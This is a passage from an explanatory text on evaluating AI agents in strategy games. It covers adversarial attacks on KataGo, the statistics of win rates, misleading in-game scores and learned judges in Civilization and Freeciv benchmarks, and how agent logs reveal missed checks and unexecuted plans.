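Researchers have searched for such weaknesses more systematically in Go, a board game with no hidden information. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play. They trained a second program, an adversary, against a copy of KataGo that had stopped learning, so the adversary could specialise in beating this one opponent. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could get the network's output for any position.

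Wang and colleagues' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so when KataGo passed while behind on points, the adversary passed too and won. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning that it didn't examine possible continuations before moving. Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary.

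The new adversary lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo did not detect the danger in time, although human players can easily learn to. The adversary won over 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

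This adversary played poor Go apart from its trick. Human amateurs could beat it, but it beat KataGo, which beat professionals. This is a real example of a cycle that Elo ratings can't represent. The ring attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and a human expert could learn it and win without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website by the same research team, reports that the May 2023 version beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search. That seems to settle the matter until someone trains a new adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, did so against three kinds of defence:

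| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with more positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries used variations on the ring. The variations looked much alike to a person, but a defence against one did not reliably work against the next. Another adversary found a separate weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play.

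The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the team's account for general readers, reports that the 65% in the table fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. One adversary that took little compute to train won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defence at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. In *ResTNet* (2024), another research group combined two types of network and reduced the original ring adversary's success rate, which had been about 70%. Tseng and colleagues call this design more robust but still vulnerable.

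The failure of the vision transformer suggests that the type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that plays only its equals may never see the strange positions a specialist would create. They have not tested this explanation directly, but suggest training against a more varied population as one possible remedy.

KataGo still beats professionals in ordinary games, so its high rating isn't false. But the rating is an average over the opponents KataGo has played, so it doesn't measure how well KataGo would do against an opponent that has studied it.

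### Testing an agent against someone who has studied it

Researchers can test a strategy-game agent in a similar way on a much smaller budget. They freeze the agent and let a few people, or another model with access to its game records, play 50 practice games against it, followed by 20 scored games on unfamiliar maps. If the agent won 95% of its games against a roster of other opponents but wins only six of these 20, the new opponents have probably found a weakness they can repeatedly exploit. The report should state how much practice they had and what they could see, because both affect how hard the agent was to beat.

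If the developers then repair the agent, testing the repair requires both replaying the old attack and giving opponents a new practice period against the repaired version, with at least as many games as before. KataGo withstood a replay of the old attack in 2023. If opponents find nothing in the new practice period, the weakness may be gone, or it may take more than 50 games to find.

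## Scoring games that last hundreds of turns

A game of Civilization can take a whole day and produce only one result, which is who won. Few studies can run enough games to make a win rate precise, so researchers also look for information in the hundreds of turns before the end. They can use the game's own score, a judge that compares positions, or a model that predicts the winner, but each of these can mislead.

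### How many games a win rate needs

The agents in the Civilization VI benchmark *CivBench* won 3 of 23 games, or 13%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true win rates that are reasonably consistent with such a result. The usual textbook formula puts it at 13% plus or minus 14 points, so the range starts at −1%, which is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated tests to show that this formula usually gives intervals that are too narrow when a study has fewer than a few hundred results. For wins and losses they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%:

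[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed win rate, n is the number of games, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three wins in 23 games give a range of about 5% to 32%. Even this range depends on treating the 23 games as repeated trials of a single agent, although they came from four model families and two scenarios.

Comparing two agents takes many more games. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives a formula for the number needed on each side:

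n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Suppose one agent wins 25% of its four-player games and another wins 30%:

n = 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.21) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

A study needs about 1,250 games per side to detect a five-point difference reliably. At the prices of the Civilization VI benchmark, 2,500 games would cost between $77,500 and $572,500, and playing them on one machine would take from seven months to more than two years. Even the Vox Deorum experiments, with more than 900 games each for GPT-OSS-120B and the built-in strategy, were too small to detect a difference of that size reliably.

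Large differences take far fewer games to detect. Telling a 25% win rate from 35% takes about 330 games per side, and telling 25% from 50% takes about 55. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) point out in *Statistical primer* that halving the difference quadruples the sample needed, and they advise researchers to decide beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter. Adding players also increases the number of games needed. In an eight-player game an average player wins 12.5% of the time, and detecting an improvement to 15% takes nearly 3,000 games per side.

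### What the in-game score leaves out

The game's own score is available for every player on every turn, but it can mislead when used as a substitute for the final result. Freeciv calculates it from quantities such as citizens, technologies, wonders and culture, whose value depends on how a player intends to win and how much of the game remains. A player who spends ten turns training settlers may score lower than a neighbour who builds a wonder, then overtake that neighbour once the new cities grow.

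*CivBench*, the Civilization V benchmark, tested how well each player's share of the total score predicts the winner. Score share was reasonably accurate overall but worked well only for conquest victories, since players who win in other ways often aren't leading on score. Ranking agents by score would therefore favour those that pursue conquest over those trying to win by building a spaceship.

*DSGBench* instead measures parts of a Civilization-style game separately. Its measures include economic growth per turn, new cities per turn and the share of all technologies that a player has researched. These can show where an agent is weak, but not how to weigh cities against technologies. An agent that founds cities it can't defend would score well on new cities per turn until it lost them.

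### Scoreboard traps

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues measured how often pairs of positions are "scoreboard traps", in which the position with the higher visible score leads to the worse final result. For example, two turn-40 positions from different games form a trap if one player has 30 points and finishes with 50, while the other has 24 and finishes with 70.

In Freeciv, the study's "final result" is the player's in-game score at the end, not whether the player won. The study therefore tests whether a player's earlier score predicts their final score, which should be easier than predicting who wins.

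Liu and colleagues took positions from recorded games and had programs play each one to the end several times. They then paired positions from different games at similar stages, and kept only pairs whose average results were clearly different. Traps appeared in all eight games:

| Game | Visible score | Share of pairs that are traps |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race to bring pieces home | 8% |
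| Settlers of Catan | Public victory points | 14% |
| Chess | Value of the pieces | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points compared with the table | 18% |
| Freeciv | In-game score | 26% or 27%, depending on the rules |
| 2048 | Running score | 31% |
| Go on a small board | Area held | 39% |
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% |

In Othello, betting on the position with fewer discs would be right about two times in three. These rates also depend on which programs play the games to the end. Most were deliberately weak or partly random, and stronger players might turn an early lead into a better result more often.

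In Freeciv, the rate fell from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last. Traps also seemed more common in longer games, at 30% in 60-turn games and 54% in 80-turn games, but that comparison used only ten games of each length. The 26% in the table comes from 120-turn games, so length alone can't explain the differences.

Traps occur even when the map and the opponents are the same. Positions from different games also have different maps, and a good map may matter more than the score, so Liu and colleagues compared an agent's training games that began from the same save. When they paired these games at the same turn, 18% to 23% of pairs were traps up to turn 69, and 7% to 10% after that.

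Language models often misjudge traps, which are pairs of positions where the one with the higher visible score leads to the worse result. Liu and colleagues showed five frontier models pairs of Freeciv positions and asked which would lead to the better result. The models were right 79% to 82% of the time on ordinary pairs but only 26% to 34% of the time on traps, where random guessing would get 50%. Results this far below chance suggest that the models mostly picked the position with the higher score. Warning them that visible scores can mislead raised their accuracy on traps only to between 32% and 38%.

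If 26% of pairs are traps, always picking the higher score is right 74% of the time. At the accuracies measured in the study, GPT-6 Astra, the best of the five models on traps, would be right about 69% of the time. A researcher who used it to judge unfinished games would be paying for slightly less accurate judgments than they could get for free by comparing scores.

### Playing saved positions to the end

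Liu and colleagues built CivHarness to measure what a position is worth. It loads a saved Freeciv game and continues it along several branches, each with its own random seed, to the end or to a chosen turn. For most of the Freeciv measurements, the built-in AI played eight branches from each position, and the position's value was the average final score. CivHarness can also restore a position and let an agent try different decisions from it, so that they can be compared.

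This value measures how good the position is when the built-in AI plays on from it. If an agent has prepared an invasion that the built-in AI never carries out, the branches will undervalue the preparation. Having the agent play the branches itself would avoid this, but every branch would then need model calls.

The team used the results to train CivTelescope, a judge that compares positions without playing them out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on 10,800 pairs of positions with known results. CivTelescope reads a text description of each position, which lists every player's score and the evaluated player's gold, technologies, cities and units, and predicts which position will lead to the higher final score. In tests it judged each pair twice, once in each order, because language models can favour whichever option comes first.

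CivTelescope was right on 77.5% of trap pairs from games it had not trained on, and on 87.8% of the other pairs. Since 26% of pairs were traps, it was right on about 85% overall, compared with 74% for the scoreboard. Its accuracy on the other pairs shows that it had not simply learned to prefer the lower score.

Two experiments help to explain the improvement. CivTelescope still judged 69% of traps correctly when the team hid every score from it, but only 11% when it saw nothing except the scores, so it avoids most traps by using the rest of the description. The team also trained two judges on the same smaller set of pairs, one with replay results as the answers and the other with GPT-5.6 Sol's opinions. The first judged 61% of traps correctly. The second managed 39%, only a little better than GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which shows that a judge trained on a model's opinions can inherit that model's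 mistakes.

CivTelescope is less accurate under rules it wasn't trained on. Under Freeciv's older "classic" rules, it was right on 59% of traps (95% interval 52% to 67%). GPT-6 Astra was right on 49%, so CivTelescope's lead was much smaller than under the rules it was trained on. Anyone who changes the rules or moves to another game will probably need to collect new replays and retrain the judge.

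A judge also makes systematic mistakes, and a large sample doesn't remove them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that running significance tests directly on language-model judges' scores produces too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. The remedy is to get true answers for a random sample, measure the judge's average error on it, and subtract that error from the full result. Suppose CivTelescope rates agent A's position above agent B's in 60% of 1,000 pairs. The researcher plays 100 random pairs to the end and finds that the judge rated A higher in 62 but A did better in only 54. The judge overstated A's share by eight percentage points, so the corrected figure is 52%. The correction is estimated from only 100 pairs, so 52% is too close to 50% to show that A is better.

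### The judge as a training reward

Liu and colleagues also used CivTelescope to train a Freeciv player, using a method they call CivMarshmallow. The name refers to the psychology experiment in which children could eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two.

Training needs a number for each position, but CivTelescope only compares pairs. It therefore compares each position with four reference positions whose final scores are known. Suppose those scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40. If CivTelescope predicts that a position will beat half of the references, the position gets a value halfway along the list, 25. If the agent's next decisions raise that share to two thirds, the value rises to 30, and the agent gets credit for five points long before the game ends. The calculation also includes the real final score, which limits how much the agent can gain from CivTelescope's errors.

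The player was another small language model, Qwen3-8B, and training ran in four phases. It began with positions that had 20 turns left, then moved back to 40, 80 and finally the full 120. The table shows how many points of final score each reward added in each phase, averaged over three training runs:

| Turns left at the start | Reward: final score only | Reward: current in-game score | Reward: CivTelescope |
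|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 80 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 8.9 |
| 120 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 2.8 |

CivTelescope's best result came with 80 turns left, where it added 77% more than the next-best reward. Traps are common in the turns that follow, and the judge's values already separate good positions from bad. CivTelescope was poor in the opening. Between turns 10 and 29, its values were almost unrelated to the final score, while the in-game score was modestly related to it. The team therefore tried rewards that start with the in-game score or the final score and shift to CivTelescope around turn 35. Both versions added about 5.2 points over the full game.

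However, the 77% overstates the benefit. Each player started a phase with what it had learned in earlier phases, and the one trained on final scores had already gained more by then, so it may have had less left to learn. After all four phases, the player trained only on final scores averaged 23.2 points in full games, compared with 23.3 for the one trained on the in-game score and 21.3 for the one trained on CivTelescope alone. The better of the two combined rewards reached 23.4. Training made a far larger difference than the choice of reward. The same language model averaged 7.4 points before training and 13.2 with the best of five prompting methods.

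So CivTelescope recognises traps much better than the alternatives, but this barely improved the finished player. One reason may be that the in-game score is a better guide across all positions than its failures on traps suggest. At every stage of the full 120-turn games, the in-game score ranked positions by final score more accurately than CivTelescope's values did. The method that does best on difficult pairs may therefore not give the best running score for whole games.

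### Predicting the winner from each turn

CivTelescope predicts a final score, but a benchmark usually needs an estimate of who is likely to win. The Civilization V *CivBench* trains a model to make this estimate for every player on every turn. CivBench runs on Vox Deorum, so language models set only the strategy.

First, the team collected 551 eight-player games. Language models took part in 307 of them, the built-in AI played 194 against itself, and the other 50 included a deliberately poor strategist. On each turn, the software recorded 23 measurements for each player, such as number of cities, world congress votes, income, military strength and how many technologies the player was behind the leader.

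Next, the team trained seven models to predict the eventual winner from these records. They chose one that evaluates all eight players together and gives them chances of victory that add up to 100%. They split the games into five groups and predicted the winners in each group with a model trained on the other four, so no model predicted a game it had trained on.

The team then checked the predictors in three ways.

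**Predictive validity** is the extent to which predictions come true. For a random turn from an eventual winner and one from a loser, the chosen predictor gave the winner's turn the higher chance of victory 86.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the in-game score alone. The predictor's errors shrank as games went on, as they should. The score provides most of the accuracy, and the other measurements help mainly with victories that don't come from conquest.

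**Construct validity** means that the predictor relies on things that plausibly help a player win. One of the seven predictors, a logistic regression, gives each of the 23 measurements a fixed weight. Its largest weights were on being behind in technology, the share of the total score, and being behind in social policies. The team tested the chosen predictor by shuffling related measurements between turns to see how much worse it became. It became worse when they shuffled the measurements of growth, score or diplomatic influence.

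**Convergent validity** is the extent to which different predictors agree. The seven predictors' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.925, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so the ratings don't depend much on the choice of predictor. All seven could still share a mistake that this agreement wouldn't reveal, because they learned from the same games and largely the same measurements.

### From chances to ratings

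For each game, the team averages each player's estimated chance of winning over all turns, giving later turns more weight, then divides that average by the strongest player's. If three players average 30%, 20% and 5%, their standings are 1, 0.67 and 0.17. A statistical adjustment removes the advantage of drawing a strong civilization.

The team then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each player a strength and uses those strengths to predict which of two players will finish ahead. The Elo formula is based on the same model, so the strengths can be reported as Elo ratings. An eight-player game provides 28 pairwise comparisons, which give much more information than the winner alone, but they aren't independent because one early war can affect them all.

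The team fixed the built-in AI's Elo rating at 1500. The null agent, a deliberately poor strategist that uses neutral weights and picks technologies and policies at random, scored 1339. Under the Elo formula, it would come out ahead of the built-in AI in about 28% of pairings, so the tactical code keeps even a random strategist competitive.

The benchmark tested seven language models, each in two set-ups. All 14 combinations rated above the null agent, and none was consistently better than the built-in AI. The best four, at 1503, 1497, 1496 and 1491, were statistically indistinguishable from it. Only 164 points separate random strategy from the best language model, so an error of 50 points would matter.

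Some combinations looked stronger when they pursued a particular victory. MiniMax-M2.5 rated 1713 in the 15 games where it mainly sought a diplomatic victory. But an agent may turn to diplomacy because it already has many allies, in which case its good position led to the choice rather than resulting from it. Starting the agent from the same saved games and assigning it a goal would separate these explanations.

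In the simple set-up, the strategist model reads the full game report. In the briefed set-up, a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, condenses details of cities, armies and events into military, economic and diplomatic briefings, and the strategist can tell it what to focus on.

| Model | Simple | Briefed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 | 1421 | 1496 | +75 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 | +67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 | −99 |

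Kimi rated 105 points above Sonnet with briefings but 61 points below it with full reports, so a benchmark that used only one format would have ranked them differently depending on which it chose. Kimi and Qwen may have had trouble finding what mattered in a long report, while Sonnet may have missed useful details that the briefings left out. Sonnet played only 28 games in each set-up, and the team warns that its ratings may not have settled. Having Sonnet write its own briefings would show whether the format or the weaker writer hurt its play.

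The language-model games cost about $10,500 in model fees before discounts. To find how many games a stable rating needs, the team added one strategist's games one at a time and refitted the model. The rating for Sonnet's simple version settled within about 20 games. Qwen's reached about 1550 early on, fell to 1450 after 20 games, and ended near 1425 after 50 or 60. A few dozen games are enough to place an agent in a broad group, far fewer than the 1,250 needed to detect a small difference in wins. But these ratings measure how far ahead an agent appears to be, so their accuracy depends on the predictor.

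### What the predictor can miss

Every turn in a game has the same eventual winner, so a thousand records from one game contain much less information about winning than a thousand records from different games. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, measured this effect in a simplified version of American football for which they could calculate the true win probabilities. With 4,101 games, the shared results cut the effective sample size by about half. The estimates were also most biased early in a game. The Civilization V predictor had data from only 551 games, and Civilization V is far more complicated, but giving later turns more weight reduces the harm from poor early estimates.

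A predictor trained on past play can also undervalue a strategy that few past players used. The team tested for this by splitting the games into those with language models and those without, then training the predictor on one group and testing it on the other. Its accuracy in the winner-and-loser comparison fell from 86.5% to 84.4%. The small drop is reassuring, but the same tactical code moved the units in both groups, so a less familiar style of play could cause a larger drop.

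The list of measurements also omits finished spaceship parts and gold in the treasury, though it includes gold income. Two players with the same cities and technologies could look almost identical even if one had nearly completed its ship. An agent that saved gold for a decisive purchase would get no credit until the purchase changed one of the measurements.

The predictor is also weak on war. Military strength and current wars contributed little to its predictions, even in games that ended in conquest. The team offers two explanations: the in-game score may already reflect military success, and the predictor uses data from only one turn at a time. An army that has just taken two cities and is marching on a capital can therefore look the same as a retreating army of equal size. If the second explanation is right, a player who fights well will be rated too low until the conquests show up in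 other figures. Giving the predictor the last 20 turns instead of one would test this.

In 146 of the 551 games (26%), the eventual winner was not the player with the highest average standing. The team corrects these games so that the winner ranks first. Without the correction, the top ten places in the overall ranking stay the same and some neighbours between 11th and 15th swap, so the correction has little effect on the main results. However, it means that the ratings combine progress during a game with the final result.

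Each of those 146 games has two possible explanations. The winner may really have been behind for most of the game and then recovered or got lucky, in which case the predictor was right. Or the winner may have been ahead in some way that the 23 measurements don't capture. The ratings can't separate these cases, but replays could. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) already uses a method of this kind, Critical State Analysis, to study key moments in the negotiation game Diplomacy without playing whole games.

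For Civilization V, a researcher could take a save from 50 turns before a surprising victory and let the built-in AI finish the game 100 times. Suppose the predictor had given the eventual winner a 10% chance at that point. If that player wins about 10 of the 100 replays, the estimate was sound and the original victory was unusual. If that player wins 60, the estimate was too low, and the researcher can compare the save with the list of measurements to find out what is missing from the list.

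## Reading the record of play for failures the result hides

An agent that loses a long game may have missed a threat, planned badly or failed to carry out a good plan. The result is the same in each case, but a reader can often identify the cause from a log that records what the agent saw, planned and did each turn.

The logs from the Civilization VI benchmark *CivBench* taught its designers more than the results or summary figures did. With only three wins in 23 full games, the results could not separate the models. The designers also tried 13 summary figures, such as gold, science and number of cities, on the 19 games of their main scenario. The share of the map explored by turn 100 differed most clearly between models (p = 0.0065), but with 13 figures to choose from, chance alone would produce a result that strong up to about 8% of the time.

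### An interface that answers only when asked

An agent in this benchmark plays by calling tools, which are commands such as "list my units" or "end the turn". Of the 76 tools, 27 look up the state of the game, and the rest take actions such as moving units, running cities and negotiating. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, produces the text each tool returns, so the same query in the same position always gets the same answer.

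The agent sees almost nothing it hasn't asked for. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), by Liam Wilkinson, one of the designers, describes an example from turn 150 of a game as Poland. The general overview lists the score, gold, current research and number of cities in four lines. It omits the Sumerian soldier two tiles away, who appears only if the agent asks for its list of units. A person would probably notice him on the map.

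Wilkinson calls this the "sensorium effect". In one game, an agent playing India built a strong science economy while France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion and was under standing instructions to use them. In another early game, an agent noticed France's cultural influence so late that it resorted to a nuclear strike, and France still won.

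The interface makes play harder, but it also makes the log more informative. If a harness sends the whole game state every turn, a researcher can't tell from the log which lines the model took into account. In this interface, each request is logged separately, so a researcher can check whether the agent ever had a piece of information.

All the models received the same playbook of more than 200 lines, which warns that they see only the information they request. It recommends checking relations with other civilizations and the spread of religion every 20 turns, along with the victory check. It also calls for a diary entry each turn, with concrete plans for the next five to ten turns. Earlier versions contained firm rules, such as spending any gold above 500 before ending the turn. The designers softened these into advice for the 23 games, so an agent that skipped a check was ignoring a recommendation.

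### How often the agents checked on their rivals

The benchmark's monitoring rate is the share of an agent's calls that it spends on the wider state of the game:

monitoring rate = strategic queries / all non-infrastructure calls

An agent's monitoring rate is the percentage of its calls that are strategic queries, such as requests for victory progress or diplomatic relations. The total excludes infrastructure calls, such as ending the turn. Suppose an agent makes 4,800 calls in a 300-turn game, and 300 of them end a turn. If 45 of the other 4,500 are strategic queries, its monitoring rate is 45 / 4,500 = 1%.

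The four model families had rates between 0.96% and 2.13%. Even with a rate this low, the agent in the example could have followed the playbook perfectly, since three checks every 20 turns come to 45 in a 300-turn game. The rate also falls as an empire grows and needs more orders, even if the agent checks its rivals just as often. A rate of 1% is therefore weak evidence of neglect, and the designers don't treat a higher rate as necessarily better.

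The time between victory checks is easier to interpret. Agents checked every 30 to 75 turns instead of the recommended 20. Depending on the model, they averaged between 3.7 and 10 checks a game, while following the recommendation would mean 15 in a 300-turn game. Strategic queries also didn't make up a larger share of calls towards the end, when a rival is most likely to be close to winning.

The eight defeats in which the agent made no victory check during the last 20 turns, when one would have revealed the threat, came from three of the four models:

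| Model | Defeats | No check in the last 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that checks every 30 to 75 turns, regardless of what is happening, has a 27% to 67% chance of checking in any given 20-turn period. The agents did so in 12 of the 20 defeats, or 60%. Such infrequent checks would therefore produce roughly this many missed warnings even if the agents were no more careless near the end than earlier.

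In the other 12 defeats, the agent checked victory progress and still lost, so more checks might not have prevented the eight either. To test this, a researcher could run pairs of games from the same saves and have the harness report victory progress automatically in one game of each pair. If the agents won more often with the reports, missing information had been causing some of their defeats; otherwise, the problem is probably how they respond to the information.

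The benchmark also has no scripted or random player that uses the same tools, so there is no reference point for judging whether a monitoring rate is good or bad. Epoch AI had such reference points when it measured fatigue, a penalty that players try to limit, in the card game Earthborne Rangers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each averaged 2.1 points of fatigue per round, about halfway between an expert, who can keep it to about 0.6, and random play, at 3.5. In Civilization VI, even a simple script that made the three checks every 20 turns would provide a baseline for the agents.

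### Whether the agents carried out their plans

The second measure compares the plans in an agent's diary with what it did over the next ten turns:

follow-through score = (executed + 0.5 × partly executed) / all commitments

Suppose an agent writes on turn 60 that it will train a settler, build a library, move two archers to a northern city and check victory progress. By turn 70 it has the settler and the library, but it has moved only one archer and hasn't checked victory progress. With half credit for the archers, its score is (2 + 0.5 × 1) / 4 = 62.5%.

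Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.2%, GPT-5.4 63.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.8%. The plans that agents didn't carry out included founding a second city, building campuses (science districts) in new cities, and checking victory progress, so an agent had intended to make at least one of the missed checks.

The agents carried out some of their plans late. The score across the three models rose from 40.8% after five turns to 57.7% after ten and 63.4% after 20. Even after 20 turns, the agents had not carried out 27.5% of their commitments and had only partly carried out another 18.3%.

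These figures come from 142 commitments in 27 diary entries, which the designers chose to cover the early, middle and late game. That sample is too small to rank the models. The published percentages are consistent with 55 commitments from Claude, 68 from GPT and only 19 from Gemini, so changing one of Gemini's labels from "executed" to "not executed" would lower its score by about five points.

Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, found the commitments and labelled them. One of the designers independently labelled 100 of them and agreed with Haiku on 92. This suggests the labels are mostly sound, but it doesn't show whether Haiku missed other commitments in the diaries. Haiku might also favour Opus, which belongs to the same family. Opus had the lowest score, which gives no sign of favouritism but doesn't rule it out.

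A harder problem is that the score counts sensible changes of plan as failures. If an enemy army appears on turn 61, an agent that trains more archers instead of building the library it had planned is marked down for a good decision. A researcher could use later diary entries to count separately the plans the agent explicitly cancelled, those that became impossible, and those it never mentioned again, which are the best evidence of forgetting.

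The playbook also tells agents to list their planned actions every turn, so they may write down things they would not otherwise have intended. The score therefore measures how well agents keep to plans they were asked to make. Nobody has yet run the same games without the diary. Before the present harness existed, only 4 of 19 development games reached a natural end, but those games also used much cruder software, so they don't show what the playbook contributed.

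### Knowing better in NetHack

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) had already found a related problem with *BALROG*, a benchmark that tests language models in six games. The hardest is NetHack, a dungeon game that can take people years to master. The researchers asked seven models five questions about NetHack outside the game, then compared the answers with how the models played.

All seven models recognised that a player should avoid eating rotten food, but five ate it anyway. Some models also died from overeating, even though their instructions warned against it.

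The results were less clear for another fatal mistake, climbing the stairs out of the first level, which ends the game at once. Six of the seven models failed to avoid it. Only two of the six, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, had both described the consequence correctly, at least in part, and recognised that players should avoid it. The other four made at least one error in their answers, so they may not have known better, a difference that the play record alone would not show.

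Paglieri and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap". It differs from the gap in the Civilization VI games, where agents failed to carry out their own written plans. It may also be partly a problem of recall, because a question about rotten food points to the danger, while a model has to think of it unprompted during a game. Asking the question just before the model eats would help to separate a failure to recall the danger from a failure to act on it. If the model then refused the food, it knew the fact but had not recalled it.

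The NetHack models were much weaker than current ones, and the best of them got only 1.57% of the way through the game. The Civilization VI games, played in April 2026, suggest that newer models still have trouble acting on what they write.

### SAGA: reviewing the plan during the game

*SAGA*, the Freeciv agent from June 2026 that makes a separate plan for each part of the empire, includes several possible remedies:

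- **Descriptions of the surroundings.** The fixed rules that describe threats also tell each unit's controller what else is nearby, how far away it is and in which direction.
- **A short summary with tools.** The planner receives an overview with alerts about threats, and can look up details of its cities, army and technology.
- **A regular review.** Every six turns, the language model compares recent actions with its current goals, marks each goal as a success, a failure or in progress, and sets new ones. A goal might be to produce three settlers and two granaries within ten turns.
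- **A post-mortem.** After each game, the model writes down which decisions helped or hurt, and uses these lessons to set goals in the next game.

The regular review does during play roughly what the follow-through score does afterwards. Certain events also trigger it early, such as enemy soldiers coming within four tiles of a city. But a rival's peaceful progress toward victory doesn't trigger an early review, and none of the planner's three tools reports it. SAGA therefore helps an agent keep to its plans more than it helps the agent notice the kind of threat that agents missed in Civilization VI.

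SAGA and five other language-model agents each played ten games of up to 150 turns against two built-in opponents. SAGA averaged 60.7 points, ahead of the next two agents at 47.8 and 43.7, but with so few games either lead could be due to chance (p = 0.06 and 0.10). The evidence for its lead in city development is stronger, since it averaged 16.3 buildings and no other agent averaged more than 7.5.

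They also removed parts of SAGA one at a time, again with ten games per version:

| Version | Score | Technologies | Buildings | Military strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.7 | 13.4 | 16.3 | 59.3 |
| No descriptions of surroundings | 45.3 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 38.3 |
| No lookup tools | 30.9 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 30.0 |
| No regular review | 45.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 67.5 |

Without the review, technology and buildings fell by more than half, while military strength held up. The researchers conclude that the planner kept reacting to threats but abandoned research and construction before finishing them. This is plausible, but technology may have fallen for another reason. In the complete system, the part that chooses research takes its instructions only from the goals set at each review, so without the review it may have had no instructions. Counting the unfinished projects in the logs would help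 to decide between the explanations.

The post-mortems seem to help other agents too. The researchers added them to all six agents and had each play five games in a row on one map. SAGA's score rose from 57 to 90, and the next two agents' scores rose from 31 to 81 and from 35 to 80. EpicStar's score fell from 23 to 17. Scores vary widely between games, so SAGA's final lead over the other two means little, but all three finished far above their averages without post-mortems. SAGA also improved between its first and fifth games on each of four maps. But each series appears to have stayed on a single map, so the agents may have learned about that map as well as about strategy. Moving to a new map for the fifth game would show how much of the improvement carries over.

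A correct lesson also has to change what the agent does. On a map with poor land, SAGA running on the weaker model GPT-4o-mini scored 31, 37, 61, 37 and 35 in five successive games. In the last two, it built too many soldiers and neglected technology. The researchers report that the post-mortems correctly identified these mistakes, but that the planner could not reliably act on the advice.

### Tracing one defeat through the log

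Suppose a rival wins a religious victory on turn 240. The researcher works backwards through the log to find the last step that went right:

| What the log contains | Likely failure | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| No request for the rival's progress | Monitoring | Send the progress automatically |
| The figures, but no mention of the threat in the diary | Interpretation | Mark the threat clearly in the reply |
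| A plan to respond, but no matching actions | Follow-through | Show unfinished plans every turn |
| A response that failed | A late or poor response | Replay from an earlier save |

The reason an agent writes in its diary may not be what produced its choice. The agent's requests and orders are firmer evidence of what it had seen and done. Each row therefore ends with a test, which the researcher should run several times from the same save, with and without the change.

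*civ6-mcp* (Wilkinson, 2026) provides the full exchange of messages with each model in the Civilization VI games, and tables for every player and city on each turn. The dataset marks a game as admissible if it lasted at least ten turns, had no failed launch and involved no reloading to undo bad outcomes. The benchmark's paper also requires a fixed version of the playbook and harness, complete logs, and a game that reached its natural end or the turn limit. Anyone who selects games by the dataset's mark alone may therefore not get the same 23.

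## What success in a game says about ability elsewhere

Researchers can use the record of play to learn why an agent won or lost, but most people who hear about a result want to know what else the agent can do. After an agent wins at Civilization, its developers might say that it plays Civilization well, that it could learn other games, or that it is good at planning, and each claim needs different evidence.

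| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can make it look true when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plays this game well | Many games against varied opponents | Luck, weak opponents, or one trick they can't answer |
| It would play an unfamiliar game well | Results in games it has neither trained on nor read about, after about as much practice as a person gets | Strategy guides in the training data, or tools that people built for that game |
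| It would plan well outside games | Results on outside tasks, both for agents that do well at the game and for agents that do badly | Another skill, such as programming, that helps with both |

Even the first claim has limits, since KataGo beats Go professionals but loses to a weak program trained to exploit it.

### The case against game victories

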